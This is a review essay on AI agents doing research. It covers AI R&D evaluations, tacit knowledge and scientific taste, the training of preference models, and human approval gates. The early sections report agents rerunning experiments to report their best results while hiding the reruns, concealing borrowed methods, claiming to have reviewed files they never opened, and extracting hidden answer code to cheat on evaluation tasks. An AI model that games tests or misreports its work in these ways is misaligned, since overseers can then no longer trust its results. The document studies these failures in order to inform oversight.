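*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI gave agents a numerical target. The agents had to invent a way of training language models that beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

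GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and at similar training times the figure was 15 per cent. Fable 5's figure was 2 per cent, effectively no improvement. That score may understate what the underlying model could do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues did not test it.

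Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look good if the agent reports the best one. If chance alone varies a method's score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns in its log as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Both agents also barely acknowledged the earlier work they had based their methods on.

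Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up, but it scored lower than the original. Claude Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also scored lower than the original when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The test uses only one human invention, and another might have been easier or harder to match.

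### Honest reports and false ones

The trials give conflicting evidence on how far to trust an agent's account of its own work. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Claude Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented results in its final papers. In Lee and colleagues' test, all 15 papers by the same model failed the integrity check, and nine claimed work the agent had not completed.

The two teams measured different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception in support of a more attractive conclusion, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between the paper, the code and the records. The agents' instructions probably mattered too. Subagents in the shadow evaluations invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught every case.

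NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, tested a simpler kind of honesty by asking 12 agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those it did not tell the user. In the runs with such false claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. A sociologist who asks an agent to read 80 studies would therefore do well to check the log to see which ones it opened.

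### Agents that choose their own questions

In some trials, the agents chose their own research questions. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest of these, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments were on small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

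The organisers hid the authorship and had two Gemini models compare 202 of the studies with similar human preprints. The agents' papers scored about 2 points higher out of 10 for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured system for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

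Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports a much larger shortage of new concepts than a gap of 0.39 suggests. A second comparison covered 166 human papers and 125 agent studies on how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Of the human papers, 90 per cent introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. A proposed fix beat the strongest existing method in 76 per cent of the human papers and 11 per cent of the agents' studies. The human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which look for these qualities, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection. The true gap is probably smaller, though selection alone seems unlikely to explain one this large.

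The agents were better at checking numbers than at interpreting them. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68 per cent treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none, the same mistake as in the shadow evaluation on tables. The agents' referees also had trouble judging a paper from its text alone. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those described the limitation. Testing criticisms by running code was more reliable. An agent turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referee had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 called minor.

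Smaller trials have had more favourable results. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an agent look for problems in other fields that a recent technology might solve, screen them for known weaknesses and get criticism from a different model. All five runs produced a finished paper, and Fujimura reports every run rather than only the successes. AI reviewers placed the papers at or near workshop level, but they read only the text. Rewording the one or two sentences that set the research area also coincided with large changes in the agent's choice of questions, so whoever wrote those sentences had already done some of the framing.

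*Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that starts with a data set and a broad objective, then spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers. Independent scientists judged 79.4 per cent of the statements in its reports accurate, so a reader would still have to find the roughly one in five that were wrong. Collaborators estimated that one run did, on average, the equivalent of six months of their own work. Three of its discoveries matched results in manuscripts it had not consulted, and the developers count four others as new contributions. The system relied on people to decide which data were worth collecting.

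### Judgement and execution

Agents have problems with execution as well as upstream judgement. In the national laboratories' test, scientists had chosen the direction and written down their standard, yet 120 of the 135 papers did not meet the requirements on method or protocol. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra apparently had the answer and still couldn't match it.

The agents in the shadow evaluations got their experiments to run. The graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the conclusions the agents drew from them, so better execution alone would not have fixed the papers. The agents' early hypotheses were sound, so generating ideas was not the main problem either. They were worse at deciding how much evidence to gather before dropping an idea.

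Some failures involve both execution and judgement. When Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, its code may have been faulty, but it also showed poor judgement if it knew the published method worked and rejected it without first suspecting its own code. Lenient checking also involves judgement, because the agent has to decide what counts as proof that the work is complete. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether their agents lacked creativity or could not abandon an early conclusion. None of these trials isolated the decision to drop an idea, for example by having a person make that decision and leaving everything else to the agent.

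### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

Progress has been much quicker on tasks with a fixed score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked agents to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, including in the upstream skills of choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the length of training.

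Fixed scores can mislead when agents exploit them. In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR warned that the model's score depended heavily on how the evaluator treated such attempts.

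In November 2026, after seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

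This is compatible with the failures in open-ended projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of Kirgis's team, explains why with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If half the work in a project becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only about twice as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 2). If nine tenths of the work does, the project becomes about nine times as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, which the essay treats as an open question.

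Some of the weaknesses may also be temporary. Kirgis and colleagues cited a test in which Opus 4.8 and other models failed to get better at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models have since improved substantially over ten games. Learning from failed attempts was one of the research agents' weaknesses, but this progress may not carry over to research, where success is harder to judge than in a board game.

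Epoch AI's November test on its own work is the best evidence here on the newest models. Hong reports that when people graded the models' work against the standard for employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although they are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review and improve a draft may not have helped much.

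## Tacit knowledge and scientific taste

The agents in the shadow evaluations could read anything on the open web, yet they misjudged what a publishable paper needs. Their graders could see what was wrong, but might have struggled to write a rule that would have prevented it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides skilled work but that nobody has fully put into words. Some scholars think it limits what agents can do in research. Before a study begins, the most important form is probably scientific taste, the ability to tell which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. Several teams have tried to train models to have this taste.

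### Polanyi's bicycle and Collins's laser

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". People pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, and Polanyi worked out the rule they follow. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist at half the speed must turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride.

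In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unsaid.

| Kind | Why it stays unsaid | In cycling | In the town project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People assume that others know it, keep it secret or don't notice that it matters | Which of the club's bicycles has a slipping chain | The council changed how it counts students and told nobody |
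| Somatic | The body holds it | Balancing | Plays little part |
| Collective | It belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part | Riding in traffic, where customs differ between countries | Migration scholars are tired of studies of closures |

Collins's best-known evidence comes from the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. Published articles described the design, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every successful team had been in contact with people who had built one, and advice from a go-between who hadn't was not enough. The length of one connecting wire mattered, for example. Some builders got it right by copying the layout of a working laser, without knowing that the length was important, so they could not have mentioned it in an article. Once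 someone had worked out that the length mattered, though, anyone could write it down.

### What a newcomer to a field doesn't know

Framing, literature synthesis, theorising and research design also depend on knowledge that is missing from the published record. Demographers may privately distrust a measure of return migration that still appears in their journals. Regular users of a survey may know that one year's answers contain a coding error that nobody has corrected. People who go to conferences can tell that a question has gone stale well before it is apparent from the journals, because the papers now appearing began as projects years ago.

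Zhang takes residential segregation as an example. An agent can write a competent research agenda on the topic, with sensible hypotheses. But it can't tell whether the leading scholars find the angle interesting or tired, whether a dispute about measurement makes the design politically risky, or whether a particular editor prefers structural to behavioural explanations. Scholars learn these things from years of conference conversations and rejected papers.

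Some of this knowledge is more valuable than the rest. Knowing about a coding error can keep a researcher from reporting a false finding, while knowing an editor's preferences affects only where a finding appears. A researcher who has never heard that others consider a topic tired might even do better work on it than one who has.

### Zhang's argument, premise by premise

Zhang, who also uses tacit knowledge to decide which tasks researchers should delegate, argues roughly as follows:

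1. Good judgement about questions and theories depends on tacit knowledge of the field.
2. Nobody can fully put tacit knowledge into words.
3. AI systems work only with knowledge that people have put into words.
4. AI systems therefore lack tacit knowledge, and this judgement has to remain human.

The first premise is plausible for sociology, where no program can check an answer. It is less convincing for mathematics, where models have settled famous problems without the contact with other researchers that conferences provide, although people had already decided that those problems mattered.

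The second premise is too broad, because some things people leave unsaid can be put into words. Balance may be impossible to describe, but the coding error in the survey would take one sentence to explain.

The third premise is the weakest, because a text contains more information than it states. English speakers say "a big red house" and not "a red big house". Few could state the rule, but language models learn it from ordinary writing, which follows the rule without stating it. Developers also train models on choices, ratings and the results of experiments. Even Polanyi's example of faces is much weaker now, because programs have learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs without being given a list of rules.

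### Learning from what experts do

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could extract tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide to dealing with a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of 320 mistakes, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to write a guide to how the experts think. Novice tutors then read one of the guides, or none, and replied to pupils' mistakes.

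GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10. Novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 with the interview-based guide and disappeared with the model's guide. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the examples left a gap of 0.48, so the rest of the improvement came from the examples.

The model's guide outperformed the interview guide mainly by making replies sound more caring. It instructed tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, whereas the interview guide listed encouragement as one option among many. The two guides did not differ significantly in how useful the novices' replies were. The experts apparently did something in practice that they did not stress when asked about it, as Polanyi would predict. However, replying kindly to a child is a very different task from choosing a research question.

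### LLM judges and scientists' ratings

Judging hypotheses is much closer to research. In a survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists rated AI hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. The team then tested whether models would give similar ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a deep-research agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini the same instructions and nine-point scale as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or probability.

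The models gave nearly every hypothesis a fairly high mark, whereas the scientists marked weak ones harshly. Urging the models to use the ends of the scale raised the standard deviation of their marks by only 0.33 points. The models also favoured machine-written ideas. DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists did not rate human hypotheses, so their ratings can neither support nor refute these judgements.

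Asking the models for scores was part of the problem. When Bao and colleagues instead asked which of two hypotheses was better, the models agreed with the scientist 53 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the models' judgements changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Bao and colleagues then trained a model on the scientists' preferences. They started with Qwen3-14B, a small model with downloadable weights, and gave it pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, along with that scientist's own hypotheses. They trained it to score each hypothesis, using only which of the two the scientist had rated higher as the training signal.

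The usual way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The curve is the same as in the Elo ratings that Co-Scientist uses, with different units.

Suppose the model gives the college hypothesis a score of 1.2 and the house-price hypothesis 0.4. The model's predicted probability that the sociologist prefers the college hypothesis is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so it is −ln(0.69) = 0.37 if the sociologist prefers the college hypothesis and −ln(0.31) = 1.17 if the sociologist prefers the house-price hypothesis. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over thousands of pairs, and a surprising choice changes the model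 more than an expected one.

Bao and colleagues added a margin so that strong preferences would count for more. If the sociologist rated the hypotheses 8 and 5, a margin of 0.1 per point would reduce the difference between the model's scores by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5. The probability would fall to 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62 and the penalty would rise to 0.47, so training would push the two scores further apart.

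### What the trained model learned

The figures below are the percentages of pairs on which each judge agreed with the scientist. The first two judges evaluated pairs from all fields.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading general-purpose reward model | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Deep-research agent, comparing pairs directly | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Trained on all fields, tested on social science | 63 | 62 | 64 |
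| Trained and tested on social science | 64 | 62 | 67 |
| Trained and tested on biology | 69 | 62 | 67 |

Reward models score outputs according to what people prefer. The general-purpose ones, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful, were little better than guessing. Training on scientists' ratings clearly helped. Specialised models did better than the general one in biology and social science, which had plenty of data, and this suggests that scientific taste differs somewhat between fields. The general model scored only 57 per cent on feasibility in biology.

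As a human baseline, Bao and colleagues measured how often independent reviewers preferred the same paper out of two, using the reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. The reviewers agreed 61 per cent of the time, and the specialised models predicted scientists' preferences with slightly higher accuracy than that.

This comparison favours the models. Reviewers assess other people's full papers, whereas the trained model predicted one scientist's opinion of short hypotheses about that scientist's own puzzle. The model also had access to the scientist's ideas, so some of its accuracy could have come from measuring how closely each hypothesis resembled them. A fairer comparison would be with a close colleague who had read the same material.

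Still, the result counts against Zhang's third premise. After learning from examples, the model was correct about two-thirds of the time, without anyone specifying what makes a hypothesis seem promising to a biologist.

### Taste from citations, journals and single researchers

Survey ratings are expensive, but citations already provide a record of scientists' preferences. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the order was reversed. Their best model was right on 82.7 per cent of test pairs, up from 69.7 before training and slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6.

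The skill carried over to other tests. Accuracy was 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, which came out after the training data ended. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. Without further training, the main model picked the paper with higher review scores 88.5 per cent of the time, and the one with more online attention 86.3 per cent of the time. The gains from training remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so the model wasn't just recognising famous names. But its success at predicting online attention suggests that it partly learned what makes a paper popular.

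Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the journal that accepted each paper instead, which avoids waiting for citations. They argue that part of a field's taste is "deposited in institutional records". This applies to Zhang's example of the editor, whose preferences leave a trace in what the journal prints. Rejected papers would show those preferences more clearly, but most stay private.

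Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, tried to model individual researchers' taste. Two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and a separate model was trained on each set of ratings. The models ranked pairs of ideas in the same order as their own researcher 77 and 80 per cent of the time. Models trained on the other researcher's ratings did nearly as well, at 75 per cent for each researcher, while models trained on the ratings of three LLMs agreed with the researchers between 46 and 67 per cent of the time. The two researchers therefore shared much of their taste, which differed from the LLMs'. The models trained on LLM ratings also received a literature review with each idea, which may account for some of the difference.

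### Whether liked ideas are good ideas

All these models predict approval. Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. They acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first. Researchers may also cite a paper because its topic is fashionable.

Scientists' ratings have a different flaw, a bias towards familiar, probable hypotheses. The scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed showed this bias, and a model trained on such ratings will learn it. A model trained on the opinions of the Cambridge physicists who dismissed Frederick Lanchester's theory of lift would have learned to rate the theory poorly.

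A stricter test of taste is whether the chosen ideas turn out well. Si and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both found expert opinion to be a doubtful guide to this. The model that Wen and colleagues trained on past results did better than the experts, so training on outcomes looks more promising than training on opinions. However, a result shows only whether a method worked, and the part of taste that matters most for framing is judging whether a question is worth answering.

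Using predicted approval as a target causes further problems. Gu and colleagues trained a small model to generate ideas that their taste models would score highly, while a second model penalised ideas that were unoriginal, impractical or unfaithful to the literature. When they removed these penalties from the version that imitated GPT-5.6 Terra's taste, Terra preferred the ideas generated with penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons. Without them, the generator had presumably learned to score well with the taste model without producing ideas that Terra preferred. Even with the penalties, the two doctoral researchers preferred the ideas generated for them to those of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in only 19 and 17 of 30 pairs, which could be due to chance.

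Tong and colleagues also trained an idea generator, and three LLM judges preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version about four times in five. No person rated the ideas or carried them out. LLM judges agreed only weakly with scientists in the survey, so this preference is poor evidence that the ideas were better.

### Supplying what people leave out

Relational knowledge is simpler to give an agent, because someone can write it down. The sociologist can tell an agent in one line that the council changed how it counts students. *Notes2Skills* (2026) describes a way to turn scientists' laboratory notebooks into instructions for agents while preserving how certain the scientist was, so that a tentative remark doesn't become a rule. It does not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never recorded.

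Bao and colleagues point out that much of what a field knows about dead ends lies in failed experiments, rejected grant applications and abandoned notebooks, little of which reaches a model's training data. They suggest training models on such material, along with replication archives and registered reports (studies that journals accept before the results are known). Such training might also make models more likely to predict that an effect is absent.

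Researchers may refuse to share some of their tacit knowledge. Few want to put in writing that a colleague's data are unreliable. They also can't share knowledge they are unaware of having, like the laser builders who had the right length of wire by accident.

An agent may also have the relevant fact and not use it. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents try to reproduce published results in astronomy. Eleven of 13 papers from the journal *Nature* left open at least one choice that the agents had to make to reach the published number. Another paper, on old stars near the centre of the Milky Way, left open which stars to include, whether to leave out part of the sky, and whether to correct a known bias in the distance measurements. These choices gave 12 possible analyses, whose estimates of how widely the stars were spread ranged from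 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Only one estimate matched the published figure of about 2.7.

The matching analysis included the correction, which the paper had mentioned. Astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, the shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is one divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond, and the correction adds 0.02 to the parallax. This makes almost no difference for a nearby star with a parallax of 10. For a star near the centre of the galaxy with a measured parallax of 0.125, it reduces the distance from 8 kiloparsecs to 1 / 0.145 = 6.9. An experienced astronomer would probably see at once that the correction mattered here. The agents had read the number but didn't connect it to the calculation until they saw its effect after running all 12 analyses.

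Wang and colleagues describe the models only as several frontier LLMs, and no astronomers attempted the same task, so the size of the agents' disadvantage is unknown. But the case shows that supplying a fact is not always enough, because part of an expert's knowledge is knowing when the fact matters. The agents found the connection by brute force, which works when an analysis takes minutes, but a sociologist can't run 12 versions of a ten-year study.

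### What remains

Somatic knowledge is an obstacle for AI agents in laboratories and the field. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports an interview with a scientist who was testing a robot in deserts and on volcanoes and couldn't get useful help from ChatGPT, because the robot's movements were too hard to put into words. Somatic knowledge matters less for work done before an experiment begins, though someone who has never handled the equipment may propose an experiment that nobody could carry out.

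Collective knowledge is harder to supply because it keeps changing. Bao and colleagues think their method can capture a field's current taste, but that capturing how a community revises it is more difficult. Scholars' standards for a good question shift as they argue about them. A model's training stops at a certain date, and the papers it learned from were already behind scholars' discussions when they appeared. If three teams began studying college closures last month, the sociologist may hear about it at a conference, while an agent would have to wait for their first drafts.

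This limit is weaker than the one Zhang describes, because it depends on access and timing. A department could let an agent read its referee reports, seminar recordings and internal messages, and update it every week. Collins holds that people acquire collective knowledge by taking part in a community that corrects their mistakes, and so would doubt that this is enough. None of these studies gave an agent that kind of access, so they can't show how much of a field's unwritten knowledge it would pick up.

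## Dividing the work between people and agents

A sociologist who wants an agent's help with the town project has to decide which tasks to hand over. Zhang suggests sorting tasks by how codifiable they are (how fully they can be broken into explicit rules and steps) and by how much tacit knowledge they need. Searching a database is highly codifiable and needs little tacit knowledge, while sensing that migration scholars have lost interest in a question is hard to codify and needs a lot.

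### Zhang's four types of task

| Type | Examples | Scope for automation | Tacit knowledge | Zhang's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Running regressions, drawing charts | High | Low | Delegate |
| Communication | Drafting prose, replying to reviewers | Medium to high | Medium | The agent drafts and the researcher judges |
| Planning | Choosing an identification strategy, drawing a causal diagram | Medium | High | The agent offers options and the researcher decides |
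| Formulation | Finding a question, seeing that a framework is inadequate | Low | Very high | The agent assists, but the judgement stays human |

Zhang argues that every stage of a project involves work for both people and agents, and rejects the simpler division in which people design studies and agents analyse the data. When a study is being designed, an agent can write the code for difference-in-differences, but someone who knows the region has to judge whether the towns would have followed parallel trends. The agent can also run the regressions at the analysis stage, though a person has to decide whether a strange result is a discovery or a mistake in the data.

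Zhang's working example is scholar-skill, which takes a project through 18 phases with 53 quality checks. It stops if the work falls short at any of five points: data safety, literature and theory, the start of drafting, citations, and ethics. When a phase creates a new task, such as a robustness check, the system sends it to another agent if it needs only code, and that agent runs it and returns the result. Tasks such as collecting new data stay on the researcher's list.

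Zhang describes the system's output as options for the researcher to evaluate, but acknowledges that a careless researcher can simply accept the first question it suggests.

Zhang says that no user study or experiment has tested the framework, and some of its ratings are debatable. Zhang would delegate literature synthesis because it is rated as highly codifiable and needing little tacit knowledge, but also says that agents can't tell which findings are credible. In the list of task types, Zhang rates choosing an identification strategy as needing high tacit knowledge, but in the table of what to delegate, "method selection" is rated as needing only a medium amount. The ratings seem to depend on how finely tasks are divided.

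The framework also leaves out how easily someone can check the result. Proving a famous conjecture is among the least routine research tasks, but it is safe to give to an agent if a proof checker can test the answer.

### A simple cost rule

The expected cost of delegating a task can be written as

cost = V + (1 − p)[(1 − s)H + sL]

V is the time spent running the agent and checking its work, and p is the chance that the output is right. If the output is wrong, the researcher either notices and does the task by hand, which takes time H, or misses the error and suffers a loss, L. The share of errors missed is s. Delegating is worthwhile if V plus the expected rework and loss from errors is less than H.

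The numbers below are invented. In both cases the task would take 10 hours by hand, and running and checking the agent takes 2.

| Task | p | s | L | Expected cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 0.8 | 0 | Irrelevant | 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 |
| Hard to check | 0.5 | 0.4 | 40 | 2 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40) = 13 |

The second task is a bad one to delegate because the researcher misses too many of the agent's errors, not because of the agent's lower accuracy. If the researcher caught every error, delegating would take 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 hours, still less than 10. Delegating stops saving time once the researcher misses more than a fifth of the errors.

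The rule is biased against agents in one respect, because it assumes that people make no mistakes. If the researcher working by hand had a 10 per cent chance of making an unnoticed error, the hard task would take an average of 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 14 hours by hand. Redoing the agent's failed work by hand would carry the same risk, so delegating would take an average of 2 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 40) = 14.2 hours, almost the same.

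Some work would take a person so long that nobody would do it by hand. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a test in which Jansen and colleagues had eight language models extract data from thousands of published studies. Together, the models produced hundreds of thousands of values in under an hour, work that would have taken a person an estimated 6,500 hours or more. Accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable, so a sensible researcher would check a sample for each variable and keep only the variables the models extracted well.

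The rule is harder to apply to upstream tasks. A poor research question can waste years, which makes L very large. It is also hard to estimate s, because a researcher may never learn that a better question was available.

### The agent proposes and the person selects

In the most familiar arrangement, the agent generates many candidate ideas and the researcher picks a few to revise. The sociologist might ask for thirty explanations of why young people don't return and keep three. This saves time because reading an idea is quicker than coming up with one.

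Having agents list ideas for a researcher to choose from works only if the list contains a good idea and the researcher can recognise it. Both conditions are doubtful. In the 2025 study by Si and colleagues, experts' ratings of untried ideas were a poor guide to how the projects turned out. The agents that Tang and Yang tested mostly kept the question in their seed papers, so a researcher choosing from their proposals would have few new questions to consider.

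The economist Kinsella reports in *Five Thoughts on Agentic Research* that Codex took about three hours to replicate a model of the British economy that Kinsella and colleagues at the Bank of England had spent 18 months building. But Kinsella found agents "absolutely useless" at refining the research questions for a new project on why some governments run budget surpluses. This is one person's experience, and Kinsella admits to being a beginner with agents.

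Selection can also help each researcher while narrowing the range of research across the field. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI made individual short-story writers more creative but their stories more alike. The paper offers this only as an analogy for research teams.

### The person frames and the agent elaborates

Here the researcher supplies the question or hypothesis and the agent develops it. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) describe a system for this in *pAI/MSc*. They estimate that turning a strong idea into a solid paper on machine-learning theory often takes around a thousand prompts, and they want to reduce that to ten interventions.

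1. The researcher supplies a hypothesis.
2. Three agents with competing goals debate the plan. One wants a question that matters to practitioners, another wants rigorous new mathematics, and another wants a good story.
3. Separate groups of agents work on the theory and the experiments, and exchange results only at set points. In earlier versions they shared everything, and each group inherited the other's blind spots.
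4. At each stage, the system checks that the required files exist and meet set standards, and sends incomplete work back.
5. The researcher remains responsible for the paper's novelty, correctness and citations, and for the decision to publish.

These design choices are based on experience building the system rather than on a controlled comparison. Abdelmoneum and colleagues caution that passing the checks does not guarantee that the science is right.

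Framing can also mean building the tools an agent works with. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) sought a faster consensus protocol, the set of rules by which computers in different places agree on the order of commands. They built a library of known mechanisms, a reusable code base and a framework for writing safety proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Using these tools, an agent found a new protocol in about 24 hours, for about $199 of computing. Its average delay was 12 per cent lower than the fastest existing protocol's when half the commands changed data, and 33 per cent lower when only 5 per cent did.

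A general-purpose agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol without the tools improved its starting protocol by 8 per cent after 20 rounds, mostly by applying known tricks. The comparison wasn't fair, because the agent's code base lacked two earlier protocols that the successful design builds on. The $199 excludes the experts' time. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that experts are needed before, during and after the search.

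Scientists also supplied the direction in the national laboratories' test, where no paper met every condition. In the protocol search, a computer could measure delay and check proofs, an advantage the sociologist's project would lack no matter how clear its brief was.

### Approval gates

A gate is a point at which work stops until a person approves it. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested gates in 200 runs on data from three modern health surveys and a population register from Qing-dynasty China. In half the runs, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything. In the other half, the model handled only the reasoning, fixed programs prepared the data and produced the estimates, and a person had to approve the research question, the identification strategy and publication. The person approved the question and the strategy before seeing the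 final estimates, much as in preregistration.

Three experts who had not been told which arrangement was used graded the results.

| | Agents alone | Gates and fixed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible question | 37% | 83% |
| Credible identification strategy | 31% | 65% |
| Text consistent with the results | 29% | 78% |
| Counted as a failure | 72% | 16% |

The last row makes the gates look more effective than they were, because Zhu and colleagues did not count a run as a failure if the person refused to approve publication. Of the 100 runs with gates, 35 lacked a credible identification strategy but only 16 counted as failures, so the count leaves out at least 19 weak studies. Stopping a bad study is valuable but doesn't produce a good one, so the rise in credible strategies from 31 to 65 per cent is a better measure of what the arrangement added.

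A further 80 runs on two of the data sets separated the gates from the fixed programs.

| Failure rate | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs. With fixed programs, removing the gates raised failures from four to seven, which could easily be chance. Removing the programs hurt the results at least as much as removing the person, so human attention accounts for only part of the effect that the paper's title attributes to it.

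In one case, the system proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban people. A standard test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began. The model's early drafts understated this problem, but the person at the last gate refused to approve the study.

Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for the share of a researcher's oversight that should go to a gate, with the rest going to general supervision:

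share = ln(χna / g) / a

Here n is the number of candidate outputs the agent produces, χ measures how tightly their quality clusters, a is the productivity of attention at the gate, and g is its productivity in general supervision. If χ is 1, a is 4 and g is 2, the best share is ln(10) / 4 = 0.58 with five candidates and ln(20) / 4 = 0.75 with ten. If χna is no greater than g, the best share is zero and the gate isn't worth having. The experiment doesn't test the formula, because nobody recorded how long people spent at each gate.

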